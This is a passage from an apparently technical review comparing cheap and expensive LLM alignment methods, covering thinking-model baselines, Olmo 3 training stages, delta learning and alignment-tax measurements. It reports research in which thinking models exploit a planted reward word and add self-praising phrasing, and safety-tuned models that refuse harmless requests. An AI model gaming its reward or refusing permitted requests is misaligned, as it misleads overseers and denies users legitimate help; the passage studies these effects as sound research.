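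On chat, cheap methods recover a smaller share of the hybrid's gain than of RLHF's, but they look far better when compared with a model trained only on maths. These experiments did not test safety. The safety evidence comes from Olmo 3, which Ai2 trained with its own, larger hybrid.

### Thinking models and their twins

Bhaskar and colleagues report 40 training runs on pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using DPO, PPO or GRPO. Most runs began with SFT on about 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was told to write out a plan before each answer. Reinforcement learning then used an 8B reward model and about 7,500 requests from real users.

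Each thinking model is compared with a non-thinking model that learned from the same Gemini answers with the plans removed, then trained on the same requests with the same reward model and algorithm. The non-thinking model is an ordinary RLHF model, so the gap between the two measures the effect of adding thinking to ordinary RLHF.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show how much the choice of baseline matters. Model judges scored all three chat tests.

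| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| SFT, no thinking | 12.1 | 33.5 | 9.9 | 18.5 |
| SFT + DPO, no thinking | 27.9 | 37.2 | 13.3 | 26.1 |
| SFT + GRPO, no thinking (RLHF) | 42.0 | 45.6 | 19.9 | 35.8 |
| SFT + GRPO, thinking (hybrid) | 50.4 | 58.7 | 22.9 | 44.0 |

SFT, the cheap method here, gained 8.4 points, which is 33% of RLHF's 25.7-point gain but only 25% of the hybrid's 33.9-point gain. SFT followed by DPO recovered 62% of RLHF's gain and 47% of the hybrid's. (Bhaskar and colleagues call their DPO on-policy, but this report counts it as offline because they sampled all its answers before DPO began.) A developer who wants most of the benefit of expensive training might therefore accept SFT plus DPO if the baseline is RLHF but reject it if the baseline is the hybrid.

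The average also hides large differences between tests. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100 and the others from 0 to 100, so WildBench tends to dominate the average. SFT recovered 39% of RLHF's gain on WildBench and 10% on AlpacaEval. It recovered 33% and 5% of the hybrid's gain on the same two tests.

A stronger baseline can also make a harmful method look less harmful. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same SFT lowered the chat average by six points, from 23.1 to 17.1, while RLHF raised it to 31.8 and the hybrid to 39.2. SFT's share of the gain was therefore −69% with RLHF as the baseline and −37% with the hybrid as the baseline.

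Thinking helped more in some training setups than in others. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it added 8.2 points with GRPO, 5.3 with PPO and 4.0 with DPO. When training began from the pretrained Llama, with SFT and then PPO, the models with and without thinking tied at 25.2.

The choice of reward model mattered more than thinking. Starting from the pretrained Llama, the hybrid averaged 39.0 with the best of three reward models and 14.8 with the worst. With the same reward models but no thinking, the averages were 33.1 and 8.8. A paper that uses a hybrid baseline therefore has to name the reward model, just as it would for PPO-based RLHF.

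### Reasoning models trained on maths

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested four reasoning models that other groups had trained on maths. SimpleRL-Zoo is the most useful of them here because its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, one of the starting models in the study. The table gives averages over the same three chat tests.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Chat average | Share recovered by non-thinking SFT |
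|---|---|---|
| None | −19.8 | – |
| SFT, no thinking | 12.0 | – |
| RLVR on maths (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 16.3 | 88% |
| RLHF | 31.0 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 34.7 | 58% |

SFT on answers with plans averaged 18.8, which beats SimpleRL-Zoo and gives a share of 107%. All these shares are high partly because the pretrained model is so bad at chat that any training in how to reply helps a lot. A researcher who chose SimpleRL-Zoo as the baseline would wrongly conclude that 6,000 examples are as good as reinforcement learning for chat, when the hybrid scored about 16 points higher than SFT.

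The other three models learned from written solutions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged −2.4, R1-Distill-Llama-8B 6.6 and OpenThinker2-7B 27.0. On the pretrained Llama, non-thinking SFT reached 7.1, slightly more than R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Adding the preference reward after maths training raised OpenThinker2's average over the chat tests and a creative writing test from 37.4 to 40.5, still below the 42.4 scored by the hybrid trained from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. The order and mixture of stages matter, so ending a pipeline with a preference stage doesn't guarantee a strong chat baseline.

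### Where the hybrid loses ground

The hybrid lowered some of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's other scores. PopQA consists of factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects. IFBench and IFEval test whether a model follows precise instructions, such as putting three numbers in the 22nd sentence or using no commas.

| Training | PopQA | IFBench | IFEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 23.8 | 75.6 | 45.2 |
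| SFT, thinking | 32.5 | 24.8 | 72.3 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 31.8 | 21.1 | 61.2 | 50.6 |
| Hybrid | 34.0 | 22.1 | 57.1 | 45.2 |

Thinking doesn't seem to have caused the losses on PopQA and IFBench, because the hybrid did better than its RLHF counterpart on both. The 1.7-point drop on IFBench could also be noise, since the test has only 294 prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell more clearly there, from 28.2 to 20.1, but most of that drop came from SFT, which had already reduced the score to 21.8.

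The 18.5-point drop on IFEval is the most serious loss. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute it to the reward model, which can't reliably detect whether an answer obeyed an instruction like "do not use commas". A short program can check this, so the obvious remedy is to add rewards based on such checks.

They tried a version of this with maths, training three thinking models from the pretrained Llama for 120 updates each, one on chat, one on maths and one on an equal mixture. The mixed model scored 24.0 on MATH-500, close to the maths model's 24.7 and above the chat model's 19.4. On AlpacaEval it scored 39.0, compared with 52.3 for the chat model. Part of that loss probably comes from training on only half as much chat, since Lanchantin and colleagues mixed the two rewards without losing any of the chat gain.

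### How far to trust the chat scores

The hybrid's lead on chat was measured on tests that closely resemble its training. WildBench, like the training set, uses requests from real users. The judges may also favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat tests.

Bhaskar and colleagues checked the judges with a blind human ranking of answers to 50 WildBench prompts. The hybrid ranked above its RLHF counterpart on 31 of them (62%). This is weak support, because the hybrid would win at least 31 about 6% of the time if each prompt were decided by a coin toss.

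The same human ranking gives a reason to distrust the model judges. They had scored the 8B RLHF model at 33.2 on WildBench and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at 16.3, yet people ranked the 70B model above the RLHF model 60% of the time. Fifty prompts are too few to be conclusive, but part of the RLHF gain that a cheap method has to match may come from responses that score well with model judges without being better to human readers.

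Thinking may also help a model exploit its reward. Bhaskar and colleagues gave extra reward to any answer containing the word "absolutely". After 70 updates, 96% of the thinking model's answers contained it, compared with 19% of its non-thinking twin's, although the twin had caught up by update 100. In ordinary training, the share of answers that praised themselves ("Here is a comprehensive response") rose by 22 percentage points for the thinking model and 11 for the twin. If a cheap method exploits its reward less than the hybrid does, that is probably an advantage.

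None of the paper's eleven tests measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests or admits when it doesn't know something. The hybrid can serve as a baseline for helpfulness in conversation, but matching it wouldn't show that a model is safe.

Many university groups could afford the reinforcement learning for an 8B model, which took 120 updates with eight answers per prompt. But the SFT answers came from Gemini, so most of the models also depend on the costly training of a much stronger one. Without any SFT, the hybrid raised the pretrained Llama's chat average to 15.6. That is higher than the 10.1 of Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but far below the 35.4 that the hybrid reached with the Gemini answers.

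The hybrid also generates more tokens. The model that averaged 35.4 used about 260 thinking tokens per answer, far fewer than reasoning models often use for maths. When Bhaskar and colleagues capped its thinking at 127 tokens, its average fell to 27.2, below the 32.1 of its non-thinking counterpart. They didn't give the counterpart a matching token budget, so the thinking model's lead may partly reflect the extra tokens.

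### What each stage of Olmo 3 adds

*Olmo 3* describes a final training stage for Ai2's Olmo 3 Think and Instruct models that combines program-checked rewards with scores from a judge model, though Ai2 usually calls it RLVR. Programs check the maths, code and instruction-following answers, while Qwen3 32B scores chat answers between 0 and 1. About a fifth of the Think prompts are general chat.

The cells below give each score after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage.

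| Model | MATH | AIME 2025 | AlpacaEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 |
| Think 32B (3.1) | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.2 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 78.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 69.1 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 83.6 |
| Instruct 7B | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B (3.1) | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

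For the Instruct models, DPO and reinforcement learning both substantially improve mathematical ability. The Think models have much less room to improve on MATH, because SFT on long reasoning traces already brings them to about 95. DPO lowered the 7B Think score by two points, and reinforcement learning then raised it by 2.7. The drop is probably not random variation, since repeated evaluations on MATH typically differ by only about 0.25 points. But the two stages together gained only 0.7 points, so DPO's share of that gain would be −286%.

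On chat, nearly all the improvement came from DPO, and reinforcement learning made three of the four models worse. For Instruct 7B, DPO alone achieved 113% of the combined gain from the two stages. This share is undefined for Think 32B because the SFT model and the final model both score 69.1, a combined gain of zero.

The comparison also depends on how long the baseline's final stage runs. Ai2 first released Think 32B after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run to 2,300 steps, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The extra training raised the AIME 2025 score from 72.5 to 78.1 and the safety score from 68.8 to 83.6, but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 74.2 to 69.1. The same cheap method would therefore look better on chat and worse on safety against the later release than against the first.

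The rise in safety is surprising because the reinforcement learning data has no safety category. It might come from the judge's scores on chat or from better instruction following, but Ai2 trained on all the rewards together, so we can't separate these explanations by comparing the checkpoints. The Instruct models' safety scores started at about 90 and fell slightly.

An outside group saw much the same trade-off at 7B. TU Darmstadt trained *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* with one more epoch of reinforcement learning on Ai2's data. According to the model card, instruction following and safety improved, reasoning held steady, and open-ended chat got worse.

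### Delta learning

Ai2 built most of its preference data with delta learning. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B writes the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B writes the rejected one. Nobody labels the pairs, because Ai2 assumes the larger model is better.

This works because the DPO loss depends on how the model's probabilities for the two answers change relative to each other. Features that both answers share mostly cancel, so the model learns from the differences. A preferred answer can therefore be useful even if it is a poor example to imitate. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that preference tuning can succeed even when the preferred answers are weak.

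*Olmo 3* directly compares imitation with delta learning. A 7B model averaged 70.3 on ten tests after its first round of SFT. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with the 0.6B model's, raised it to 72.9. Ai2 suspects that the model had already learned from better examples. The experiment shows that DPO can improve a model using answers that no longer help as SFT examples. It doesn't show that a weak teacher is enough, because Qwen3 32B itself averages 83.2 on these tests.

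The quality of the rejected answers also matters. For the Instruct model, Ai2 first had GPT-4.1 judge answers from a pool of strong models, which gave an average of 55.4. Including weak models in the pool and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4. Delta learning alone gave 57.6, and combining the two kinds of data gave 60.4.

Delta learning makes offline DPO cheaper because it needs no annotators or reward model. It also complicates the case against using DPO on other models' answers. That approach did badly in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, but it helped Ai2, whose pairs all come from other models. Careful tuning may partly explain Ai2's result, since it tried several learning rates and dataset sizes, and scores on some tests fell when it used too much data. The method still relies on Qwen3 32B, so its full cost includes training that model.

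Ai2 also ran the four-way comparison needed to tell whether DPO replaces reinforcement learning or only supplements it.

| Training of the 7B Think model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT + reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT + DPO + reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

DPO achieved 144% of reinforcement learning's average gain as a replacement and added 2.2 points as a supplement. On IFEval, though, it lowered the score by 2.0 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 4.9. The ten tests don't cover chat or safety, and Ai2 evaluated each model only once. Reinforcement learning also stopped after 1,000 steps, and the longer 32B run suggests that more training could have raised scores further. DPO looks like a good replacement for a short run of reinforcement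 learning on reasoning tasks, but not for one meant to teach precise instruction following.

### Public checkpoints as baselines

The model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* lists the public checkpoints for each stage of the Think and Instruct models at 7B and 32B. Researchers can download an SFT checkpoint, apply their own cheap method to it, and compare the result with Ai2's DPO and final checkpoints. This gives them the three scores needed to calculate what share of the gain their method recovers, and they don't have to run any reinforcement learning themselves. One pass through the 7B Think reinforcement learning data initially took Ai2 about 24,000 GPU-hours, and later about 6,700 with better software.

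Checkpoints can also serve as starting points for new controls. TU Darmstadt's extra epoch was a control for OlmoLogic, a model trained on logic problems with the same amount of compute. Without this control, readers couldn't tell whether OlmoLogic improved because of the logic problems or because it trained for longer.

A downloaded checkpoint comes from one training recipe with fixed data and rewards. Testing it several times measures the noise in the test, but not how much the result would change if Ai2 trained the model again. Finding out what the final stage would have done without the judge's chat rewards requires a matched pair of training runs, like those of Bhaskar and colleagues.

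Ai2 also chose its checkpoints partly by their scores on the tests in *Olmo 3* and partly by trying them out. For the Instruct models, it accepted lower maths scores after DPO in return for shorter answers. A cheap method that beats this DPO checkpoint on maths may do so only because Ai2 made that trade. Researchers can partly account for these choices by adding tests that Ai2 didn't use for selection and by reporting answer lengths.

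The choice of starting checkpoint matters most for safety. The SFT data for Think 7B contains about 90,000 safety examples, so a small safety dataset applied after that stage only supplements Ai2's safety training. To find out whether the small dataset can replace that training, researchers have to start from the pretrained model or repeat the SFT stage without the safety examples.

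## How does the choice of baseline change the alignment tax?

After safety training on 1,000 examples, one reasoning model scored 7 points lower on reasoning tests than before. It still scored 16 points higher than the chat model its developers had built it from. Both comparisons are reasonable, but only the first shows an alignment tax.

The choice of starting model determines whether there is an alignment tax. It usually doesn't affect the ranking of a cheap method and an expensive one, because the starting score cancels when both methods start from the same model. The ranking depends much more on whether the two methods make the model equally safe. A large tax can also come from poorly chosen data or training settings, so on its own it is weak evidence of how much alignment itself reduces performance.

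### Definitions of the tax

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described the tax as the worry that aligned models may be weaker than "raw or unaligned models". Its alignment method was a prompt with 14 example conversations, so the researchers could measure the tax by testing the same model with and without the prompt. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse but improved the 13B and 52B models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of every size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than adding the prompt did.

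Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separated three costs:

- A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, compute and pay for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

Leike, then at OpenAI, guessed that InstructGPT had cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Cheap methods have a small development tax more or less by definition, but it is unclear whether a larger performance tax offsets that saving.

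Leike also suggested expressing the performance tax as the extra compute an aligned model needs, when answering, to regain its old score. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the extra compute is 30%, though Leike writes 40%.)

In 2022 the unaligned baseline was the pretrained model. Against that baseline, the tax was strongly negative for most uses, because pretrained models are awkward to work with. A reasoning model has more possible baselines. Qwen3-32B lost 2.4 points on AIME 2024 in the stages after reasoning RL. That loss is a tax compared with the checkpoint before those stages, but the finished model is clearly no weaker than the pretrained one.

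Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use the reasoning model just before safety training as the baseline. If its capability is C₀ and the safety-trained model's is C, the tax is

$$T = \max(0,\; C_0 - C).$$

They also define a tax for a single training step by comparing an update for both safety and reasoning with an update for reasoning alone. To first order, this tax is −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩, where η is the step size and g_s and g_r are the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. It is positive when the gradients conflict, because the safety part of the update then makes reasoning worse.

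The two definitions can give different results. Sun and colleagues' method raised a 14B model's average on five capability tests from 73.35 to 73.84, so by the first definition there was no tax. But the safety training also included maths, code and other reasoning tasks, and training on those tasks alone might have raised the average further. Measuring any such loss would require a control model trained only on the reasoning data.

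### Two baselines for one experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Tax*, 2025) took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by SFT on reasoning traces, and trained it further on one of two safety datasets. In their own dataset, DirectRefusal, each harmful request is followed by the same chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. The other has 1,000 harmful requests from a dataset by Jiang, Xu and colleagues (*SafeChain*, 2025), with a long chain of thought before each answer.

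Both runs used SFT on all the model's parameters, with five passes through 1,000 examples. Huang and colleagues then tested the models on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To measure safety, they gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and used a classifier to count the harmful answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
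|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| + SafeChain data | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| + DirectRefusal data | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |

SafeChain scored 7.09 points lower than the reasoning model but 15.55 points higher than the instruction-tuned model. DirectRefusal scored lower than both, by 30.91 points against the reasoning model and 8.27 against the instruction-tuned model.

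The reasoning model is the right baseline for measuring how much capability the safety stage removed, while a developer asking whether reasoning training and safety training were worthwhile together needs the instruction-tuned model as the baseline. The DirectRefusal model reasons worse than the instruction-tuned model but gives far fewer harmful answers. The SafeChain model reasons better than the instruction-tuned model but gives harmful answers almost twice as often, so calling its 15.55-point gain a negative tax would be too generous.

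Both safety runs used very little compute. DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight H200 GPUs (1.3 GPU-hours), and SafeChain took about fifteen (2.0 GPU-hours). The SafeChain figure excludes the compute a 70B reasoning model used to write the examples. DirectRefusal therefore had almost no development tax, but its performance tax was very large.

The size of SafeChain's tax is less certain. Nearly half of the 7.09 points comes from AIME, where the model solved nine problems instead of twelve. It also answered 14 fewer of the 198 GPQA questions and 21 fewer of the 500 MATH500 questions correctly, so there is probably a real loss.

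Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other 32B reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO, using only GPQA to measure reasoning.

| Reasoning model | Safety data | GPQA, compared with reasoning model | GPQA, compared with instruction-tuned model | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | SafeChain | −7.1 | +11.1 | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | −23.2 | −5.1 | 60.4% → 0.8% |
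| R1-Distill | SafeChain | −1.0 | +14.1 | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| R1-Distill | DirectRefusal | −15.2 | 0.0 | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| LIMO | SafeChain | −8.1 | +1.0 | 29.5% → 30.5% |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | −14.6 | −5.6 | 29.5% → 1.2% |

With SafeChain, LIMO lost eight points and became no safer. R1-Distill lost 15 points with DirectRefusal, which left it with the same score as the instruction-tuned model. Its tax is therefore 15 points if the baseline is the original R1-Distill, or zero if the baseline is the instruction-tuned model.

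There are two reasons to be careful with the instruction-tuned baseline. Huang and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the origin of all three reasoning models, but Jiang and colleagues list the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B as the origin of R1-Distill. That would mean R1-Distill and the baseline were both trained from the same pretrained model, and the baseline is not an earlier stage of R1-Distill. The baseline's score also depends on how researchers test it. Cho and colleagues measured 81.6 on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, far above the 65.2 here, although both groups got 91.6 for s1.1-32B. With the higher score, SafeChain's average gain over the instruction-tuned model would be about 10 points instead of 15.55.

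### When the starting score cancels

Suppose a cheap and an expensive method both start from a model with capability C₀ and finish at C_cheap and C_exp. Subtract one tax from the other, without rounding negative taxes up to zero:

$$(C_0 - C_{\text{cheap}}) - (C_0 - C_{\text{exp}}) = C_{\text{exp}} - C_{\text{cheap}}.$$

C₀ has disappeared. To find out which method costs more capability, and by how many points, researchers only need the two final scores.

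Sun and colleagues provide a real example. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for safety by SFT on STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 examples, and separately with PPO, using a reward for safe answers. The two models came out about equally safe, with average safety scores of 82.77 and 83.50. Capability started at 65.50 and fell to 61.46 with STAR-1 and 62.10 with PPO. The taxes are 4.04 and 3.40, and they differ by 0.64, exactly like the final scores. Measured from an instruction-tuned model that scored 50, both taxes would be negative, and the difference would still be 0.64. (It's also tiny. One more correct AIME answer would change the five-test average by 0.67.)

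The starting score doesn't cancel out of percentages in this way. PPO's tax is 16% smaller than STAR-1's when the model starts at 65.50. With the same final scores and a starting score of 63, PPO's tax would be 0.90 and STAR-1's 1.54, so PPO's would be 42% smaller. The share of the gain recovered depends on the starting score for the same reason. Researchers who claim to have "halved the alignment tax" therefore have to name the starting model, unlike those who report a difference in points between two methods with the same start.

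If the methods start from different models, with capabilities C₀ and C₀′, the starting scores stay in the calculation:

$$(C_0 - C_{\text{cheap}}) - (C_0' - C_{\text{exp}}) = (C_{\text{exp}} - C_{\text{cheap}}) + (C_0 - C_0').$$

A model with a smaller alignment tax can still end up with a lower score if it started lower. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with DirectRefusal, LIMO's tax on GPQA was slightly smaller than R1-Distill's, at 14.64 points against 15.16. R1-Distill still finished 5.55 points higher because it started 6.07 points higher. A developer choosing between the two finished models should compare their final scores and safety rather than their taxes.

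Comparing the tax of a small safety dataset on a new reasoning model with a published tax for PPO-based RLHF on an older model can mislead, because most of the difference may come from the models. Running both methods from the same checkpoint avoids this problem but rules out some expensive baselines, such as Olmo 3 Think, because no public checkpoint has its reasoning training without the safety examples.

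### Comparing methods at equal safety

SafeChain's tax on s1.1-32B was less than a quarter of DirectRefusal's, but it removed only half as many harmful answers. We can't tell from these two results which dataset is better. Dividing each tax by the safety gained doesn't solve the problem, since removing the last few harmful answers may add much more to the tax than removing the first few.

It's better to compare whole curves showing the trade-off between reasoning and safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, saved a checkpoint after every pass through the safety data and plotted each one's reasoning score against its safety score. They compared each method's Pareto frontier, which contains only the checkpoints that none of the method's other checkpoints beat on both scores. Researchers can get more points on the curve by varying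 the learning rate or the number of examples.

Suppose a cheap method produces one checkpoint with 70% safe answers and a reasoning score of 60, and another with 90% and 50. An expensive method applied to the same starting model gives 80% and 58, then 95% and 54. At 90% safety, the cheap method scores 50, and a straight line between the expensive method's checkpoints gives about 55, so the cheap method's tax is about five points larger. Comparing the cheap method's first checkpoint with the expensive method's last would make the cheap method look six points better at preserving reasoning, but those checkpoints differ in safety. The straight line is a guess, and an expensive-method checkpoint near 90% would give a better estimate. If the two methods' curves of reasoning score against safety cross, neither method is better overall, and the choice depends on how much safety the developer needs.

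A zero tax may just mean that the safety training had no effect. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the original model to save memory. The model's reasoning average went from 57.8 to 58.0, but its safety scores on all three refusal tests did not change.

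A model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers, so a comparison at equal safety also has to count refusals of harmless requests. The original s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless questions in XSTest, many of which sound dangerous. After ordinary SFT on DirectRefusal, it refused about half of them. Researchers should match methods on unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, or count the unnecessary refusals as lost capability.

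### Data that doesn't suit the model

Jiang and colleagues concluded that SafeChain made two reasoning models safer while preserving their abilities in maths and code. Huang and colleagues found losses with a sample of the same data and said the two results conflict, but the experiments differed in almost every way.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 40,000 | 1,000 |
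| Harmless prompts | 55% | None |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Models | R1-Distill, 7B and 8B | s1.1, R1-Distill and LIMO, 32B |

Jiang and colleagues trained on 16 times as many examples as Huang and colleagues, counting repeats, so the amount of training can't explain why they saw less damage. The harmless prompts and lower learning rate may have helped. The match between data and model probably mattered too. The SafeChain answers came from R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which had learned from R1, as had both of the models Jiang and colleagues trained. When Huang and colleagues trained an R1-Distill model on SafeChain, it answered only two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly. They suspected that data resembling a model's own output does less harm.

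Jiang and colleagues' safety gains were modest, though. Training on SafeChain raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's share of safe answers on StrongREJECT from 36.4% to 53.4%, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, went from 39.3 to 39.6. They also trained the model on the same prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, which have no chain of thought. That raised the share of safe answers to 95.2% but lowered the LiveCodeBench score to 14.5. The GPT-3.5 answers look less like the model's own, but they also made it much safer, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from the mismatch and how much from the added safety.

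Some of the apparent capability gains are also suspicious. The same model's score on HumanEval, another programming test, rose from 39.0 to 63.4 with SafeChain and to 62.2 with the GPT-3.5 answers. Safety data is unlikely to teach programming that well. Sun and colleagues measured 89.6 for the original model, so Jiang and colleagues' starting score was probably low because of how the model formatted or generated its answers. Comparing against a starting score that is too low understates the alignment tax.

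Xie and colleagues tested the mismatch explanation more directly with distribution-grounded refinement:

1. Take a safety dataset that other models or people wrote.
2. Ask the model that is about to be trained to put each chain of thought and each answer into its own words.
3. Throw out rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens or talk about the rewriting task, and use the original text in their place.
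4. Run SFT on the result as usual.

One experiment used DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, a dataset that teaches a model to assess whether a request is harmful before responding to it. The starting model, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8 on four reasoning and knowledge tests and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe answers, original → rewritten |
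|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% → 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% → 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% → 98.4% |

For DirectRefusal, the tax fell from 39.3 points to 9.1, though part of that drop may reflect slightly weaker safety. R1-ACT gives clearer evidence because its tax fell from 36.7 points to 15.5 with no change in safety, although both R1-ACT models gave harmful answers to about 40% of BeaverTails prompts. STAR-1 improved by only 3.4 points, so a mismatch can't explain all of its tax. On s1.1-32B, rewriting DirectRefusal reduced the tax from 21.4 points to 8.3, while safe answers fell from 97.0% to 93.9%.

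Xie and colleagues also found that models whose maths answers changed more after training did worse at reasoning. This is weak support for their explanation, because a model that can no longer solve a problem will write a different answer whatever the cause. A second experiment is more convincing. They trained on 600 DirectRefusal examples and varied how many were rewritten, and accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. But this doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch, because rewriting also replaces DirectRefusal's single fixed thought with many different ones, and the repetition may have caused the damage.

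The instruction-tuned baseline is even less reliable here than in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Xie and colleagues give Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an average of 40.2, so the model trained on rewritten DirectRefusal data appears to be 8.5 points better. But that average includes a MATH500 score of 19.2, and Cho and colleagues measured 77.2 for the same model. Using their score raises the baseline's average to 54.7, which is 6 points above that of the model trained on rewritten data.

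*ThinkSafe* (2026) extends this idea by having the model generate its own safety examples, which gave Qwen3 and R1-Distill models a good combination of safety and reasoning.

### How much of the tax is due to alignment

Changing the training method can remove most of the tax even with the original DirectRefusal data. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on R1-Distill models of 7B, 8B and 14B. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their maths, science and code scores close to the original levels. A few scores dropped slightly, such as the 14B model's in programming.

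LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, whose rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that r = 1 was enough, whereas the changes from full fine-tuning had an effective rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers of the 14B model. Their explanation is that refusing takes a change in only one or a few directions, and that full fine-tuning makes many unnecessary changes that interfere with reasoning.

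They worked this out for a simple linear model that has learned an old task and then trains on a new one. Let C be the error of a model that has forgotten the old task and always outputs zero. Full fine-tuning leaves an error of at least C on the old task. LoRA leaves at most about

$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d},$$

where r_new is the rank the new task needs, r is at least that large, and d measures how many directions the old skill is spread over. With a rank four higher than necessary, the error is at most 3.4% of C if d is 118.5, but up to 26% if d is 15.5. So LoRA should work well when the new behaviour is simple and the old skill is complex, as they assume for refusal and reasoning.

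As a check, they gave safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, and LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off. That fits the theory if following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning. But the model was also much smaller than the others, which could be the real reason.

These results make it useful to split a method's tax into two parts. Let C_m(s) be the capability a method leaves at safety level s, and let C*(s) be the best that any known method achieves at that level from the same start:

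$$C_0 - C_m(s) = \underbrace{[\,C_0 - C^*(s)\,]}_{\text{due to alignment}} + \underbrace{[\,C^*(s) - C_m(s)\,]}_{\text{due to the method}}.$$

The first part can only overstate the loss due to alignment, because someone may still find a better method. For s1.1-7B, Xie and colleagues combined their rewritten DirectRefusal data with QLoRA and got a reasoning average of 59.2 with 98.7% safe answers. Full fine-tuning on the original data gave 18.5 with 99.5% safe answers. Of the fully fine-tuned model's 39.3-point tax, alignment therefore accounts for about zero (−1.4 points) and the method for 40.7. However, Xie and colleagues tested unnecessary refusals only for models trained on the original datasets, so the QLoRA model might still refuse too much.

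An expensive baseline gives another estimate of C*(s). Huang and colleagues used only SFT and warned that the tax they measured might not carry over to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint reaches the same safety with a smaller loss, the extra loss comes from the cheap method. If the loss is just as large, alignment itself may be responsible, or both methods may share a flaw such as badly matched data.

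## Can safety tuning on a small dataset match reinforcement learning?

Fine-tuning on about 1,000 safety examples takes a few GPU-hours, and on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 it comes close to reinforcement learning on most safety tests. On Qwen3 and IBM's Granite, it recovers a much smaller share of the gain from reinforcement learning. The best-known studies of small safety datasets don't include reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much safety a developer gives up by using a small dataset instead. Reinforcement learning does better in two later papers that make the comparison, but their experiments favour it in several ways.

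### The superficial alignment hypothesis

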